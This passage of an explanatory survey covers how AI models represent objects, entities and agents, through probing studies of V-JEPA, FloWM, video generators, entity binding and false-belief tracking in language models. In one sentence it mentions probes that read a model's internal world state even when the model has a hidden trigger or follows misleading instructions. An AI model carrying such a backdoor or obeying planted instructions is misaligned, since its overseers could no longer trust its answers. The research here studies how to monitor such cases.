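A model can pass or fail these tests for reasons unrelated to the impossible event. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) plots surprise frame by frame for several V-JEPA models and finds nearly the same curve for the possible and the impossible video. A little noise can then determine which video has the higher average surprise.

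Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, marked where and when each violation becomes visible, then recomputed surprise for those patches alone. They looked most closely at a small V-JEPA partway through its training on head-camera videos from infants and young children. Judged by whole-video surprise, it passed 66 of 150 pairs, but in 19 of those, surprise at the violation was not higher for the impossible video. It failed another 24 pairs even though surprise at the violation was correct. By the end of training, the two measures agreed more often, on about 89% of pairs. For a much larger V-JEPA, accuracy on continuity rose from about 68% to 73% when only the marked patches were counted, so irrelevant errors elsewhere in the video cannot explain its success on these pairs.

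Surprise can also depend on the type of motion. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) simulated a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. For each setting, they made one video where the ball stopped at platform height and another where it kept falling. V-JEPA 2 had a higher average prediction error for stopping in both settings, even though the ball should stop when the platform is there. On the original IntPhys, a preference of this kind would give the right answer in one setting and the wrong answer in the other, so it cannot explain V-JEPA's 98% score.

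Their probes suggest that the surprise measure does not fully explain the low scores on IntPhys 2. A linear probe trained on V-JEPA 2's activations separated possible from impossible IntPhys 2 clips with only 57.9% accuracy, although the same kind of probe identified changes in colour and brightness with 97.7% accuracy. The researchers had averaged the activations over large regions, so probing smaller regions might reveal more. On simpler scenes, *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) finds that the middle layers of V-JEPA 2 best separate possible from impossible events.

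### Finding hidden blocks in a grid

McMillen and Yilmaz (2026), in *Grid or Nodes?*, looked for hidden objects directly in the memory of a learned simulator called FloWM. It simulates a room where six coloured blocks slide across a floor of square cells and bounce off the walls. An agent moves around the room with a camera that has a 60-degree field of view. FloWM receives 70 frames and the agent's actions, and then only the next 70 actions. At each of those last 70 steps, a probe predicts the exact cell of every block from the memory, which guessing would get right less than 0.1% of the time.

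FloWM's memory is a map of the floor with 33 × 33 cells and 256 activations in each. FloWM keeps five copies of this map, one for blocks that stand still and one for each of the four directions. At every step, each moving copy shifts by one cell in its direction, so whatever FloWM has stored about a block moving east travels east even when the camera points west. A learned layer mixes the copies, which lets FloWM track a block that changes direction after a bounce. FloWM generates its predicted frames from this memory, so its output depends on the memory by design, but the memory never holds a block's position as a number.

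McMillen and Yilmaz read the memory with two probes. The single-cell probe applies the same weighted sum to each cell and picks the cell with the highest score, so it can find a block only if the memory stores information about it in the block's own cell. This probe has 1,282 parameters per colour, about one for every activation in a cell across the five copies. The other probe is a network that takes the whole map as input and has 7.06 million parameters per colour, more than half as many as FloWM.

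The small probe found 95.7% of the blocks inside the camera's field of view, and the large probe found 96.5%. For blocks outside it, the small probe found 66.1% and the large one 88.6%. About a quarter of the large probe's correct answers for hidden blocks therefore required more than a weighted sum of the activations in one cell. The large probe computed part of the answer itself, by combining information from neighbouring cells or by combining activations nonlinearly. We can't tell which, because the two probes differ both in size and in how much of the map they take as input.

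FloWM must store information about these blocks, since the large probe has no other source, but it does not store all of them directly as a block at a location. A researcher who used only the large probe would conclude that FloWM keeps track of nearly nine-tenths of hidden blocks, while one who used only the other probe would conclude that it keeps track of two-thirds. When the researchers trained the large probe on blocks with more varied motion, it found 93% of the blocks in its training videos but only 6.2% in new ones.

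FloWM receives no frames in the second half of a video, so even the blocks "in view" are not visible to it. It generates a frame from its own memory and writes it back into the cells that the camera would cover. McMillen and Yilmaz attribute the higher scores in those cells to this step and recommend comparing memories only on blocks out of view.

### One record per object

For comparison, they built a tracker that keeps a separate record for each block, with its position x and velocity v along each axis of the floor. At every step the tracker moves the block forward and, if it receives a new sighting z, corrects the position:

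x ← x + v, then x ← x + K(z − x)

K lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the sighting is more reliable than the prediction. When no sighting arrives, only the first step applies, so the block keeps moving in the record while it is out of sight. This method, called a Kalman filter, also uses the sightings to correct the velocity.

The tracker has a large advantage over FloWM, which has to work from pixels. The simulator gives the tracker the outline of every visible block, the block's position to within about a pixel, and the location of the walls. At the end, the simulator also identifies which record belongs to which block. Even so, the tracker at first found only 47% of hidden blocks, because small errors in velocity add up. If the estimate is off by 0.05 cells per step, the position is wrong by two cells after 40 steps. When the researchers made the tracker round each velocity to 0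 or 1 cell per step along each axis, it found 91%.

McMillen and Yilmaz then gave the blocks velocities that FloWM's five maps do not cover. The table shows how many out-of-view blocks each system found.

| | One cell per step, straight | One cell per step, diagonal | Two cells per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| FloWM, original | 72.7% | 3.5% | 4.2% |
| FloWM, fine-tuned on the new motion | 39.1% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
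| Tracker, unchanged | 89.9% | 93.1% | 4.9% |
| Tracker, with a speed of 2 also allowed | 91.0% | 94.1% | 93.9% |

The unchanged tracker could follow diagonal motion because it treats the two axes separately, but it also lost the faster blocks until the researchers allowed a speed of 2. FloWM would need 25 copies of its map to cover all the new velocities as it covers the old ones. So FloWM keeps track of hidden blocks only if they move in ways its designers provided for, which is much narrower than a general representation of hidden objects.

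The tracker's records all share one format, as a category of object requires. But people designed that format, and the simulator supplied the perception, so the tracker's scores do not show that a network would learn such records. FloWM did better in one case, when a block had been visible in only one frame. After a gap of 100 steps or more, it still found the block about 30% of the time, while the tracker almost never did, because one sighting cannot be used to calculate a velocity. FloWM apparently gets the direction of motion from that single frame, through a cue the researchers could not identify.

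### Do hidden processes continue?

Objects can also change while hidden. If a candle burns behind a screen, it should be shorter when the screen is removed. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026) tested whether video generators account for such changes, using 225 tasks. Each task gave the generator a starting image and an instruction to begin some process, hide it and reveal it again. Ordinary generators had to cover the scene or turn off the light, while generators with a steerable camera had to turn the camera away and back.

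Ma and colleagues kept the videos that followed these instructions. They counted a video as a success if the multimodal model Gemini 3.1 Pro judged that the process had continued while out of sight, that it was physically plausible, and that the scene was still coherent, with nothing vanishing or jumping.

| Generator | Process continued | Scene coherent | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | 17.4% | 66.5% | 8.7% |
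| Sora 2 Pro | 13.1% | 69.7% | 8.1% |
| Genie 3 (steerable camera) | 2.9% | 27.3% | 0.0% |
| HY-WorldPlay (steerable camera) | 0.0% | 88.2% | 0.0% |

Some of these processes are hard to generate even in full view, so hidden processes need to be compared with visible ones. When nothing blocked the view, Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro continued the process in 84.6% of videos on average and fully succeeded in 46.2%. In one example, an air mattress with an open valve deflated normally in the light but stopped when the light went out. When automatically checking whether a process had continued, Gemini agreed with human raters in 79.5% of cases, slightly more often than the raters agreed with each other. Errors of that size could not produce the large drop seen when the process was hidden.

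HY-WorldPlay's scenes usually came back into view intact, but none of the processes in them had progressed, so the model showed one part of permanence without the other. A model could produce this result by storing a picture of the scene. VMem, a generator with a built-in memory, behaved similarly in examples that Ma and colleagues examined by eye. It reproduced the first frame accurately but did not continue the process.

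*LiveWorld* (2026) makes the same criticism of earlier video generators, saying that they freeze whatever leaves the view into a static snapshot. It proposes a separate component that keeps updating the parts of the world the camera cannot see. Other 2026 benchmarks of what learned simulators retain include *MemoBench* and *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*.

Ma and colleagues suspect that the training data cause much of the freezing. Generators with a steerable camera are trained partly on computer-generated videos in which the camera moves through a motionless scene. In the few cases where such a generator did continue a process, it tended not to turn the camera as instructed, so the process stayed in view.

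## Do language models track the individual things a text describes?

A language model has to keep track of the things a text describes from words alone. Suppose a story says, "The apple is in Box 1. The key is in Box 2. Sam moves the apple to Box 2 and takes out the key." To work out what is in Box 2 at the end, a reader has to keep the apple and the key apart, connect each to the right box, and update those connections after each event. Researchers call this entity tracking. It involves the same binding problem as a picture of a red square and a blue circle. Sam's beliefs about the boxes are a separate matter, because he could be wrong.

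### Beakers and chests

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, examined whether two early language models, BART and T5, keep internal records of the individual things a text describes. They trained the models further on texts from two simple worlds, then fitted linear probes to the activations. Alchemy has beakers of coloured liquid and instructions to drain, pour or mix them, and TextWorld is a text adventure with chests, keys and doors.

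In Alchemy, the probe received only the activations at the words that describe a beaker's initial contents and had to predict its contents after all the instructions. This can work because BART and T5 process the whole text in both directions before generating output, so activations at an early word can reflect later events.

| Method | Beakers correct | Texts with every beaker correct |
|---|---|---|
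| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9% | 0.4% |
| Assume nothing changed | 62.7% | 0.0% |
| Guess the most common contents | 32.4% | 0.0% |

Most of the 75.5% is easy to get because many beakers never change. The probe did better in TextWorld, where it recovered every fact in 53.8% of texts, while guessing the most common answers did so in only 1.8%.

To test whether the models use this information, the researchers took two texts that began identically but ended by draining different beakers. In the activations from the first text, they replaced those for the beaker drained in the second text with the second text's own, giving a combination in which both beakers should be empty. T5's next instruction was consistent with two empty beakers 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the unedited texts. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*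 (2024) treats this as tentative evidence of an approximate representation, which seems right. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) found that supplying the true state of the beakers during training improved a model's predictions of both the state and the text, compared with training on text alone.

It is less clear where the network stores this information. In Alchemy, a probe could hardly recover a beaker's final contents from the description of any other beaker. But in TextWorld, probes did only 1 to 3 percentage points worse when they used the mentions of a different object, such as the words "old key" to tell whether the chest is open. A probe can therefore recover facts about a thing even if the network doesn't store them with that thing.

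### Swapping two tags

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed a mechanism for connecting things to their properties. In their account, the network adds a tag, which they call a binding ID, to the activations of a name and to those of the property that goes with it. For "Alice lives in Paris, Bob lives in Rome", the activations at the four important words are roughly

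Alice: e(Alice) + p₁  Paris: c(Paris) + q₁
Bob: e(Bob) + p₂  Rome: c(Rome) + q₂

where e and c encode the person and the city, and the p's and q's are the tags. The tags p₁ and q₁ need not be the same numbers, as long as the network matches p₁ with q₁ and p₂ with q₂.

We can't observe a tag by itself, but we can estimate the difference d = q₂ − q₁. To do this, we take the activations at the second city and subtract those at the first, then average the result over many texts with different cities. The particular cities cancel out, which leaves the difference between the tags. Now we add d to the activations at "Paris" and subtract it from those at "Rome":

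Paris: c(Paris) + q₁ + d = c(Paris) + q₂
Rome: c(Rome) + q₂ − d = c(Rome) + q₁

The text is unchanged, but Bob's tag p₂ now matches the tag at "Paris", so the model should answer "Paris" if we ask where Bob lives. It should also place Alice in Rome. If we also swap the tags of Alice and Bob, the two changes cancel and the model should give its original answers.

Feng and Steinhardt ran this test on LLaMA-30B with sentences such as "Alice lives in the capital city of France", so the model also had to supply the capital's name. The table shows how often the answers matched the original text, after a correction for the model's general preference for whichever answer came later.

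| Edit | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Random change of the same size to the countries | 98% | 100% |

This is strong evidence that the model uses the tags, at least with two people. The same tags also work in other kinds of text. In texts about three people, the researchers replaced the tags with ones estimated from sentences of the form "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively". Accuracy was 87%, compared with 88% for tags estimated from the original kind of text. It was 71% with tags from descriptions of coloured shapes and 30%, about chance, with no tags. So the tags are not specific to people or to one sentence pattern, as we would expect if the model used a common format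 for things in general. The format isn't universal, though, because a different model doing a multiple-choice task tied each answer letter directly to its option without a separate tag.

### Reading out who has which property

If the activations record which words belong together, a probe should be able to recover whole statements. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) built such probes in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", a propositional probe should return WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). It reads each word's content, such as a name or an occupation, from that word's activations, then binds the pieces into statements.

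The researchers trained the probes on simple template sentences with a fixed list of properties. The probes still worked on texts rewritten as short stories or translated into Spanish, which is good evidence that they generalize within that list. They also recovered the correct information in three settings where the model's own answers contradicted the text: when the input contained misleading instructions, when the model had been trained to respond to a hidden trigger, and when its answers followed gender stereotypes.

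### From two people to twenty

Most studies of binding up to 2025 concluded that models retrieve a property by its order of mention. On this account, a model asked for Bob's city would identify Bob as part of the second pair, then retrieve the city from that pair. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested this on longer lists.

Their method uses two texts. Text A is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" Text B pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam, and Tim with tea, and ends with the question of what Ann loves. The researchers run the model on B, copy its activations at the last word, just before it retrieves the answer, and insert them into a run on A. The model's answer then shows what the copied activations contained.

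| Mechanism | What the copied activations specify | Answer in text A |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second pair | jam |
| Lexical | whatever goes with Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | the word "pie" itself | pie |

The reflexive mechanism is useful because these models process text from left to right. In "Tim loves tea", the activations at "Tim" cannot contain anything about tea, because the model computes them before it reaches that word. When asked who loves tea, the model therefore can't search for a name marked with "tea", but it can follow a pointer to "Tim" that it stored at the word "tea". To check that the copied activations held a pointer rather than the finished answer, the researchers changed B's answer to a food that did not occur in A. The model no longer gave B's answer, presumably because A contained nothing for the pointer to point to.

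All nine models in the study, which had 2 to 72 billion parameters, mixed the three mechanisms. With 20 groups of items, the positional mechanism alone determined the answer near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers in a small Gemma model, and many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups. Its influence in the middle weakened steadily as the researchers lengthened the list from 3 groups to 20. This explains why studies with two or three pairs had found order of mention sufficient.

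Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarise the mixture in a formula for the score of item i:

score(i) = w_P · N(i; P, σ²) + w_L · [i = L] + w_R · [i = R]

P, L and R are the places in the list that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms pick out. N is a bell curve centred on P, and it is wider when P is in the middle of the list. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and the w's are weights fitted to the data. The formula's predicted probabilities had an average similarity score of 0.95 with the Gemma model's, where 1 means identical. Order of mention alone scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for giving every item the same probability, because it assigns all the probability to a single place that is often wrong.

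Irrelevant text between the groups weakened the lexical mechanism and further blurred the positional one. With 10,000 tokens of this text, the positional signal nearly vanished in the first half of the list, except for the first group.

### Fillers and roles

Feng and Steinhardt's tags can bind by addition only because each word has its own activations. If a network added the activations for Alice, Paris, Bob and Rome into a single list, the total would contain e(Alice), c(Paris), e(Bob), c(Rome) and all four tags. It would be the same if Alice lived in Rome and Bob in Paris. To store a whole sentence in one place, the network needs another way to bind each person to a city.

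The filler-role account, which also describes Othello-GPT's board, uses multiplication instead. Zhang and McCoy fitted it to the activations at the full stop, which summarise a sentence such as "the actor will see the chef", and derived their linear probes from the result. With each word as a filler f and its grammatical role as r, they write the activations as

h = W·vec(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

where vec turns the table of products into a list, and W and b convert that list into the network's own activations. To find the subject, we subtract b, undo W as far as possible to recover the table T, and multiply T by the vector u_subject that cancels every role except the subject. We then compare the result with the filler for each candidate word:

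score(word) = f_word · (T u_subject)

Every step is linear in h, so the calculation reduces to one weighted sum and a constant for each word, which is a linear probe. A probe for the object uses u_object instead and keeps the same fillers. These derived probes were about as accurate as trained ones, so "actor" seems to have much the same code whether the actor sees or is seen. Zhang and McCoy also ran a causal test, using the formula to calculate how activations should change if one subject replaced another. Editing the activations this way affected the model's output almost exactly as real activation patching did.

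But a grammatical role doesn't identify an individual. In "The actor will see the chef. The chef will see the nurse", the chef is the object of the first sentence and the subject of the second. The formula represents both mentions with the same filler, and would do so even if they referred to two different chefs, so something else would have to record that they are the same person.

### Changing what is in the boxes

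Unlike the stories discussed so far, those in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) have objects that change location. Each story has seven boxes and instructions to put, remove or move objects. The researchers probed CodeLlama-13B at the last word before its answer. Probes for whether a mentioned object was in the box being asked about were nearly 90% accurate, compared with about 50% for guessing. Probes for which box each mentioned object was in, regardless of the box being asked about, were less than 30% accurate, compared with about 12% for guessing.

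Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant mentions when it reaches the question, rather than updating a record of all the boxes as the story unfolds. A failed linear probe could have missed a record that was encoded differently, as the first Othello probes did. But the researchers also found no updated contents at the earlier instructions, and the model's mistakes support their conclusion.

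Those mistakes come from how the model handles removal. When it reads "Remove the jar from Box 2", it marks the word "jar" with a tag that makes it a less likely answer for every box. Erasing the tag brought the jar back into the model's answers, but erasing the corresponding information at the box number had no effect. The shortcut works in ordinary test stories because each object occurs only once. Tang and colleagues predicted which kinds of story would make it fail and wrote 300 of each. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object.

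| Story and question | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

The hat story is a questionable test because its instruction makes no sense and a reader might suspect a misprint. The pill stories are a fairer test. When the researchers erased the tag in the stories where a pill had wrongly disappeared, the pill came back in 73% of cases for the smaller model and 74% for the larger one. The larger model got the peach story right, which shows that it can take the order of events into account, so more capable models may not make these mistakes.

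### Does a tag stand for a thing?

The removal tag behaves as if it stood for a word rather than an individual object, because removing one pill affects the other. It is harder to tell what binding IDs stand for. The network assigns them by order of mention, but they could still stand for individual things. A hospital may number its patients in order of arrival, and each number still stands for a patient because it stays with that patient from then on.

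Feng and Steinhardt found that the tag is separate from the name. When they replaced the activations at the first person's name with those of another first-mentioned person, the model connected the new name to the original country. The tag also isn't simply the word's position, because the model's answers hardly changed when they altered the apparent positions of the two names in the text and kept the rest of their activations the same.

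The tag may still stand for a place in a list. In the experiment with Ann and her pie, the positional signal picked out whoever came second in the new text, and in long lists the model confused neighbouring groups. If the tags identified people the way patient numbers do, they should not get less distinct in the middle of a list. Each person in these experiments appears in only one statement before the question, so we can't tell whether the tag belongs to the person or to the statement.

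Giving one person two names would test whether tags stand for people or for single statements. Suppose a text says that Alice lives in Paris, then continues, "Alice's patients call her Dr Lee. Dr Lee drives a red car." If tags stand for people, "red" should carry Alice's tag, and swapping the tags at "Alice" and "Bob" should give Bob both the home in Paris and the red car. If each statement gets its own tag, only the home should move. A correct answer about Alice's car would not be enough to show that tags stand for people, because the model could work out who Dr Lee is when it reaches the question.

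Things that split or merge would provide another test. If someone cuts a green rope in two and dyes one piece red, a model that tracks things needs a separate record for each piece, with both green at first and only one changing to red. The word "rope" can't distinguish the pieces, just as "pill" could not distinguish the two pills. Liquids merge in Alchemy when one is poured into another, but Li, Nye and Andreas probed for the contents of each beaker, and the beakers never merge. A probe that followed the liquids would have to represent two liquids becoming one.

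## Do models treat agents as a separate kind of thing?

A ball lies still until something pushes it, but a hen can walk across the yard by itself. If we know that the hen wants to eat, we can predict that it will head for the feed, wherever the feed is. If someone moves the feed without the hen seeing, we expect the hen to try the old place first. A model with the category "agent" should distinguish things that move by themselves from things that move only when pushed, predict what agents do from their goals, and represent what each agent believes separately from what is true.

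There is less evidence about agents than about objects and places, and most of it comes from language models. Researchers seem to have looked much less for an agent category in image encoders, video encoders and learned simulators.

### An oar with a headache

In English, animacy, the property of being alive and sentient, limits which verbs and adjectives fit a noun. In *When Language Models Fall in Love*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2023) gave ten language models pairs of sentences such as "Naomi had cleaned a fork" and "That book had cleaned a fork". The models assigned the sensible sentence a higher probability in more than 80% of pairs, and some did better than people, who preferred it in about 87%.

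A model could do this just by learning that "cleaned" rarely follows "book". Hanna and colleagues therefore turned to stories in which an object behaves like a person, taken from earlier experiments on human listeners. In one story a nurse talks to an oar, which cries about a storm and complains of a headache. The original experimenters measured a brain response that is stronger for words that don't fit. It was strong when listeners first heard about the oar, but by the third mention it was no stronger than for a sailor in the same story. For the language models, Hanna and colleagues measured surprisal instead:

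surprisal = −log₂ p(word | text so far)

A word with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of about 10 bits. The surprisal of "oar" also dropped sharply after the first mention. At the third mention it was still significantly higher than that of "sailor" in most models, though not in the largest.

Repetition alone could explain the drop, because language models readily predict words that have already appeared in a text. Another story avoids this problem. A diamond tells a girl that he likes to eat erasers and sing, and the story ends by describing him as either "foolish" or "valuable". All the models gave "foolish" a higher probability than "valuable", although without the story they gave "valuable" the higher probability. But they might have responded only to the general tone of the story and not to the diamond. Hanna and colleagues note that other researchers built a simple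 model that does this.

They then reduced the context to a single verb, in 10,000 fragments such as "The chair spoke and began to". They compared each model's next-word predictions with those it made after "The chair began to" and after the same words about a person. Adding "spoke and" moved the predictions towards those for a person in every model. The strength of the effect varied a lot between fragments. "Angry" was a likely next word for a cart that "noticed", but "ring" was still the most likely next word for a telephone that "sighed".

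Even this doesn't show that the models treat the chair as an agent, since a word like "laugh" is more likely after "spoke and began to" whoever spoke. It would be more convincing if, in a story with a singing peanut and an ordinary almond, the model predicted that only the peanut would fall in love. The experiments also measured only the models' output, so they don't show whether the models have a common internal code for animate things. The tests concern speech and feelings more than movement, so a model could pass them without representing that a hen can start moving by itself and a chair can't.

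### Predicting an agent from its goals

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a network called ToMnet to predict what other agents would do. The agents moved around a grid of 11 by 11 squares with walls and four coloured objects. Each agent received a reward between 0 and 1 for reaching an object, depending on its preferences, and lost 0.01 for every move. ToMnet saw how an agent had behaved in earlier grids and then predicted its behaviour in a new one. It works in three steps:

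c = f(episode₁) + f(episode₂) + …
m = g(moves so far, c)
prediction = h(current grid, c, m)

Here c summarises the agent's lasting character, m summarises its current state of mind, and f, g and h are networks trained together only to predict behaviour accurately. But when Rabinowitz and colleagues limited c to two numbers, agents with the same favourite object had similar values of c.

ToMnet's predictions also reflected the penalty for moving. In one experiment, 20% of the agents lost 0.5 per move instead of 0.01. Such an agent would lose 3 by walking six extra squares, which is more than any object is worth. A single long detour therefore shows that the agent has a low movement penalty and strongly prefers the distant object. A short walk to the nearest object shows much less, because the agent might like that object or might just be avoiding further moves. Accordingly, after a detour,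 ToMnet predicted that the agent would seek the same object again from anywhere in a new grid. After a short walk, it predicted that the agent would probably take whatever was near. This resembles the expectation that Kinzler and Spelke attribute to infants, that agents pursue their goals by efficient means.

However, ToMnet did not have to identify which things are agents, because its input identified the agent and it made no predictions about anything else that moved. Rabinowitz and colleagues leave the distinction between animate and inanimate things to future work. A successor, ToMnet+, also infers social relations between agents, and according to *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023), it predicts where an agent wants to go with over 80% accuracy.

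A violation-of-expectation test could examine whether a video model distinguishes agents from other objects and uses their goals to predict what they will do. Suppose a small shape repeatedly moves to a ball and ignores a cup, and then the ball and the cup change places. A model that uses goals should predict that the shape will go to the ball's new position, while a model that only extrapolates familiar motion should predict the old path. If the shape had rolled down a slope each time, the old path would be the right prediction.

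The tests of V-JEPA and similar models described earlier only tested physics, and some recent work on learned simulators has the same limitation. *LeWorldModel* (2026) uses videos of an agent that navigates towards a goal, but measures surprise only when the agent changes colour or jumps to a random position. Both events would be just as strange for a ball, so they don't test whether the model represents the agent's goal. A test of that would show the agent walking away from its target for no reason.

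Rabinowitz and colleagues also tested ToMnet on beliefs. The agents saw only the squares around them and had to visit a marked square before collecting their favourite object. Sometimes the objects switched places when the agent reached the marked square. ToMnet was given the whole grid, yet it correctly predicted that an agent would head back to the old location if the switch had happened out of the agent's sight. It could have done this without representing what the agent believed, by learning that distant changes don't affect an agent's next move. Its predictions did weaken gradually with distance instead of changing abruptly at the edge of the agent's view. But they also depended on how far each agent could see, which ToMnet had to infer from past behaviour.

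### What Noor believes about the milk

In a false-belief story, something changes without a character noticing. In a story from *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024), a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers added a statement about the milk to each version and asked whether it was true according to Noor and whether it was actually true.

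| Statement | Noor sees the swap? | True for Noor? | Actually true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pitcher contains almond milk | yes | yes | yes |
| The pitcher contains oat milk | yes | no | no |
| The pitcher contains almond milk | no | no | yes |
| The pitcher contains oat milk | no | yes | no |

They trained linear probes on the output of individual attention heads in the language model Mistral-7B, taken at the end of the statement. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was actually true. Probes on most heads could not predict whether it was true from Noor's point of view, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers did so with more than 80% accuracy.

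A probe that read only the words "does not see" would get half the answers wrong. As the table shows, half the statements are true for Noor when she sees the swap, and half are true for her when she doesn't. A probe that read only whether the statement was actually true would also get half the answers wrong. The right answer depends on both facts together, and no weighted sum of the two separate facts can produce it, as with the black and white discs in Othello. The network must already have combined them in some form, though perhaps in a simpler way than by representing Noor's beliefs.

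Zhu and colleagues then tested whether the models use this information. While a model answered questions about such stories, they changed the output x of selected heads to

x + ασθ

where θ is the probe's direction for "true for the character but actually false", σ is the usual spread of activations along that direction, and α sets the strength. The table shows how often the models were right about the character's belief. "Both" means that a model got both versions of the same story right.

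| Model and change | Character sees | Character does not see | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, none | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B, probe's direction | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B, none | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, random direction | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-7B, probe's direction | 63% | 74% | 38% |

The last column, the share of stories with both versions right, is the most informative. Each question had two possible answers, so pushing the model towards the one that did not match reality would help in one version of the story and hurt in the other. That seems to be all that happened in DeepSeek. In Mistral, the share nearly doubled, so its answers came to depend much more on what the character had seen.

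### Looking up who saw what

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced more of the computation, mainly in Llama-3-70B. They used stories in which two characters each fill a container, such as one where Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. When asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model answers "coffee". When asked what Bob believes it contains, the model answers "coffee" if the story says that Bob can see what Carla does. Otherwise it answers "unknown", as its instructions require.

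The researchers ran the model on another story, in which Carla goes first and fills the cup with tea. They copied its activations at the last token before the answer and inserted them into the run on the original story. Activations taken after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 stories. Activations from layers 34 to 52 changed it to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. At that stage the activations evidently hold a pointer to the first drink, and the model looks up the drink afterwards. Much the same mechanism ties attributes to entities in stories without any beliefs.

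The model takes another step when one character can observe another. Prakash and colleagues took the activations at a sentence saying that one character can observe the other and copied them into a story where the first character cannot. Copying them in layers 10 to 23 changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink. In layers 24 to 31, the answer changed only when they also copied the activations at the question. They conclude that the model stores a tag at the sentence about seeing and retrieves it when it processes the question.

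In these basic stories nobody has a false belief, because each container is filled only once. To answer correctly, the model needs to track only who filled what and who saw whom. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also works in the collection that Zhu and colleagues took Noor's story from, where beliefs can be false. Prakash and colleagues ran their main experiments only on stories that the model already answered correctly.

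### Belief as one context among others

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied cases where belief and reality conflict, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A linear probe at the colour words classified each colour as belief or reality with perfect accuracy. This is weak evidence, since the two sentences are worded differently and the probe already worked in the first layer.

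Steele and colleagues found a small subspace of the activations that controls which colour the model gives as Anna's belief. The same subspace controlled the answer about reality almost as strongly (87% to 95%), so it holds the colour but does not separate belief from reality. The model separates them when it processes the question. It normally completes "The cup is" with the true colour, "red". The researchers inserted a small part of the activations from a text about someone's belief that another object was a third colour. The answer always changed to "blue", the colour Anna believes the cup to be, rather than to the third colour. The inserted part therefore selects Anna's version of the facts without supplying a colour. When the researchers removed this part from the language model OLMo-2, its accuracy on Anna's belief fell from 96% to 0%, while removing a random part of the same size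 had almost no effect.

The model can also infer a belief that the text doesn't state. In another story, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them paint. Changing whom Carol sees changed the model's answer about her belief in 99% of cases. Steele and colleagues varied the order of the painters, so a model could not answer correctly by just repeating the last colour.

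These are good controls, but the tests of selection between belief and reality involve only one believer at a time, so they don't show that the model keeps a separate record for each agent. The mechanism may also not be specific to agents. Steele and colleagues report in a companion paper that the same mechanism handles fiction, counterfactuals and other times. The model may therefore treat "Anna thinks" much like "in the novel" or "last year", as introducing a context in which different things are true. If so, it could answer questions about false beliefs without representing agents as a separate kind of thing.

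Other results point to specialised components. *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system that searches for mechanisms inside networks, reports that small Pythia models have attention heads for world knowledge and for beliefs. Ablating these heads impaired the corresponding abilities, and the heads and abilities emerged together during training. This would fit Steele and colleagues' account if the heads help select a context.

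### Small changes to the story

Critics argue that models pass false-belief tests because their training data contains so many of them. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Michal Kosinski in which GPT-4 solved about as many newly written tests as six-year-olds. The survey also describes the best-known objection, from Tomer Ullman. In a standard story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes that it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that the person believed it contained chocolate.

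More recent models do better. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested models on new stories based on Ullman's alterations, because models might have seen the originals in training. Several of the models write out their reasoning before they answer. The table adds up the published scores and shows four of the 14 problems separately because they proved much harder than the rest.

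| Model | Score on ten problems | Score on four hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 10 | 0 |
| Claude, without reasoning | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9 | 0 |
| Grok 3 mini | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 8.5 | 1 |

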